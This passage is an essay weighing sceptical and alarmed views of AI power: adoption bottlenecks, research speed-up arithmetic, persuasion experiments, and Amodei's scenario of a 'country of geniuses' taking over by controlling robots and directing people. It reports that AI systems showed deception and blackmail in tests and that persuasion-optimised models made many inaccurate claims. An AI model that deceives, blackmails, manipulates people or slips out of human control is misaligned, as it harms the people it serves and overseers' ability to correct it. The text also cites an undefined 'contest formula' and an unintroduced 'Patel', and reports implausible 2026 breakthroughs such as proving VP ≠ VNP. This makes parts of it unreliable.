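The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most detailed sceptical case. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They argue that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to compare species on a single scale. In any case, they think what matters is power, "the ability to modify one's environment". Technology has enormously increased human power while human biology has hardly changed, so they see AI as the latest of many tools that make people more powerful.

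Scott Alexander, in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), answers the complaint about measurement with the parody about supersized machines. He adds that Mozart was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew, even if nobody can rank Mozart against Einstein. His reply doesn't address the distinction between intelligence and power, which Narayanan and Kapoor are right to draw, because a tool adds to the power of whoever controls it.

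Their account of history can also support the opposite conclusion. If human power comes from technology, then something that invents technology much faster than people do could become powerful the same way. Whether people would share in that power depends on whether they stay in control. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can stay in control through measures such as audits and monitoring, without any scientific breakthrough. Alexander agrees that such measures are valuable while machines are close to human level, but doubts that they would work against a much more capable opponent. He compares relying on them to using a good password against a national intelligence service.

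Their other main argument is that AI changes society only when people use it, and people adopt new technology slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor restate the argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), writing that many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside it, so the AI can't remove them by improving its own design. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the enormous costs.

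Alexander replies that the most aggressive users of AI matter more than the average user. The hospitals were cautious about sepsis tools, but he cites a study in which 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. He expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to matter most, and notes that the US Defense Department signed AI contracts worth $800 million in 2025. The contracts don't show that the software works, but one army's early use of an effective AI weapon would affect who wins a conflict more than slow adoption of AI across a thousand offices.

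*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the related objection that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, this doesn't make AI like earlier technologies. A gradual start is compatible with both views, so slow adoption in the first few years can't show which is right.

### What thinking faster can't speed up

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, believes AI can become very powerful, but he also sees limits to what it can do. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he names five things that limit how much progress greater intelligence can bring: the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, laws and other human constraints, and the laws of physics.

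A little arithmetic shows how strong such limits can be. Suppose half the time in a research project goes on thinking, and the other half on waiting for experiments, deliveries and permits. If a machine thinks *s* times as fast as people and nothing else changes, the project speeds up by a factor of

2*s* / (*s* + 1).

With *s* = 10, the project goes 1.8 times as fast. With *s* = 10,000, it goes just under twice as fast, because the waiting takes just as long. During a one-week experiment, a machine that fast could do work that would take about 190 years at the original speed.

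A clever researcher may also need fewer experiments, or find a way to run many at once. Amodei expects intelligence to work around the obstacles in this way over time, and estimates that powerful AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. He imagines millions of copies of such an AI, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, yet expects them to speed up biology only about tenfold.

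Even a twofold lead can be decisive against a rival who faces the same delays. If speed were the only source of strength, a side that worked twice as fast would win 67% of the time with *m* = 1 and 97% with *m* = 5. So we can't tell from the limits on what intelligence can achieve whether the more intelligent side will win.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei compares powerful AI to a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, that suddenly appears somewhere in the world. He thinks this "country of geniuses" would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. Although it would have no bodies, he says it could take control of existing robots and vehicles, or direct people it had never met. He rejects the view that AI systems will inevitably seek power. He also rejects the view that they will reliably do as they are told,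 because companies have already seen deception and blackmail in tests.

The comparison may assume too much. A real country of 50 million has farms, factories and an army, and its enemies can't switch it off. Amodei's version would begin with none of these and would depend on electricity from its neighbours. It would first have to acquire resources without alarming them, and he doesn't estimate how likely it is to succeed. His remark that people often direct others they have never met shows that a body isn't essential, since generals and chief executives work that way. But people obey generals because of the institutions behind them, as Patel would point out.

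Kapoor and Narayanan developed their own view of these limits with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which announced a new research organisation. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs faster, but each drug still needs clinical trials that take years. They criticise both people who ignore such bottlenecks and people who treat them as permanent, and ask whether computer simulations or better regulation could shorten the trials.

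This account is more persuasive for whole societies than for conflicts. Drug companies must wait for regulators, but an intelligence agency can often use a new codebreaking method as soon as it works. Anyone estimating how quickly AI brings power therefore has to specify which kind of power they mean.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks where a computer can check the answer and how well it does on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Diplomacy and military strategy are open-ended too, so success in mathematics may be a poor guide to how well a machine would conduct a war.

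The AI researcher François Chollet suggests that there may be little left to gain from greater intelligence. In remarks quoted by Asia Times, he compares improving intelligence to "making the ball rounder", which at some point hardly makes a difference. If he is right, most fields have little headroom. Chollet offers this as a conjecture, however, and in chess and codebreaking there turned out to be plenty of room above the best people. He also accepts that machines would have other advantages, such as greater processing speed, which would also matter in a contest.

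### Persuasion and forecasting

If intelligence has to work through other people, a great deal depends on persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. They think people already do these things about as well as anyone could, because most of the remaining error is unavoidable.

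Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran one of the largest tests of AI persuasion, which *Science* published in December 2025 as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. The three experiments involved nearly 77,000 British adults and 19 language models, which argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the ratings of those who had talked to a persuasive model with those of a control group who hadn't.

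Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the right instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Combining the best methods shifted opinions by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 points among people who had disagreed at the start, but nearly a third of the factual claims the model made under this combination were inaccurate.

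A shift of 16 points can take someone from mild disagreement to mild agreement, a large change for a conversation that typically lasted about nine minutes. But the participants had agreed to take part and were paying attention, while in an election most voters would ignore the AI or also hear from the other side. Much of the effect had also worn off a month later. The experiment didn't test the prediction directly, because it measured ratings on a scale rather than whether people would act against their own interests. It also didn't compare the models with skilled human persuaders.

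A smaller 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues comes closer. People took a quiz for money while either a language model or another person, who could earn a bonus for succeeding, tried to talk them into particular answers. The model succeeded more often, including when it argued for wrong answers that cost the quiz takers money. This counts against the prediction, although the human persuaders had no special training, and getting a few quiz questions wrong is much less serious than losing a pension.

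A machine may not need to be more persuasive than people to change politics. A human canvasser would need 750 years of full-time work to hold nine-minute conversations with ten million voters, but a machine could hold them all in one evening. An opposing party could do the same, and the two efforts might then largely cancel out.

Alexander concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose a good example in forecasting, because there may not be much room to improve. But he sees no reason to place the limit at the current human level. He suggests that in 1980 they would have named professional pundits as the best possible forecasters. Since then, the psychologist Philip Tetlock has identified ordinary people who forecast much better than others, and the website Metaculus has found better ways to combine many people's forecasts.

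In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that Alexander has misunderstood them. They don't think biology fixes human ability. Better polls and training improve forecasts, and AI can too, because people will use it. They claim that forecasting, unlike chess, needs only fairly simple calculation, so a well-trained team with simple tools can forecast nearly as well as the data allow.

This makes the claim clearer but less relevant to power. If the human side may use every new AI tool, the machine might never surpass people, because its abilities would count as theirs. But a party, company or army with the tools could still get far ahead of one without them.

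### Rivals with similar machines

How far ahead anyone can get depends on how quickly others catch up. In the autumn of 2026 the leading AI companies were close in capability. Anthropic and OpenAI each disproved the exponential-time hypothesis in October, proved VP ≠ VNP on the same day in November, and separately found the secret weaknesses in encryption. If two rivals are about equally strong, the contest formula gives each an even chance of winning, whatever the value of *m*.

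Bostrom worried that one project might improve its machine so quickly that nobody could catch up. A lead of a few weeks would normally matter little, but it could matter a lot if the leading machine doubled its abilities every few days. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect this, because building and using powerful systems depends on chips, data and customers as well as better designs. No machine has yet improved itself that quickly, so neither side can point to a past case.

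According to *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026), Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, wants to keep the balance by giving everyone superintelligence, which in the formula means keeping *a* close to *b*. This could work for competing companies or political parties. It is riskier where attack is easier than defence. For example, if everyone in a town had a key to every door, burglars would gain more than householders.

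Equal access also does not address a contest between people and the machines themselves. In a post on X cited in the same story, Meta's own chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said he finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. Nobody knows whether such a machine is possible. But a much smaller lead might be enough for people to lose control if they had already put machines in charge of their companies, power stations and armies, because the machines would then have the resources they lacked at the start.
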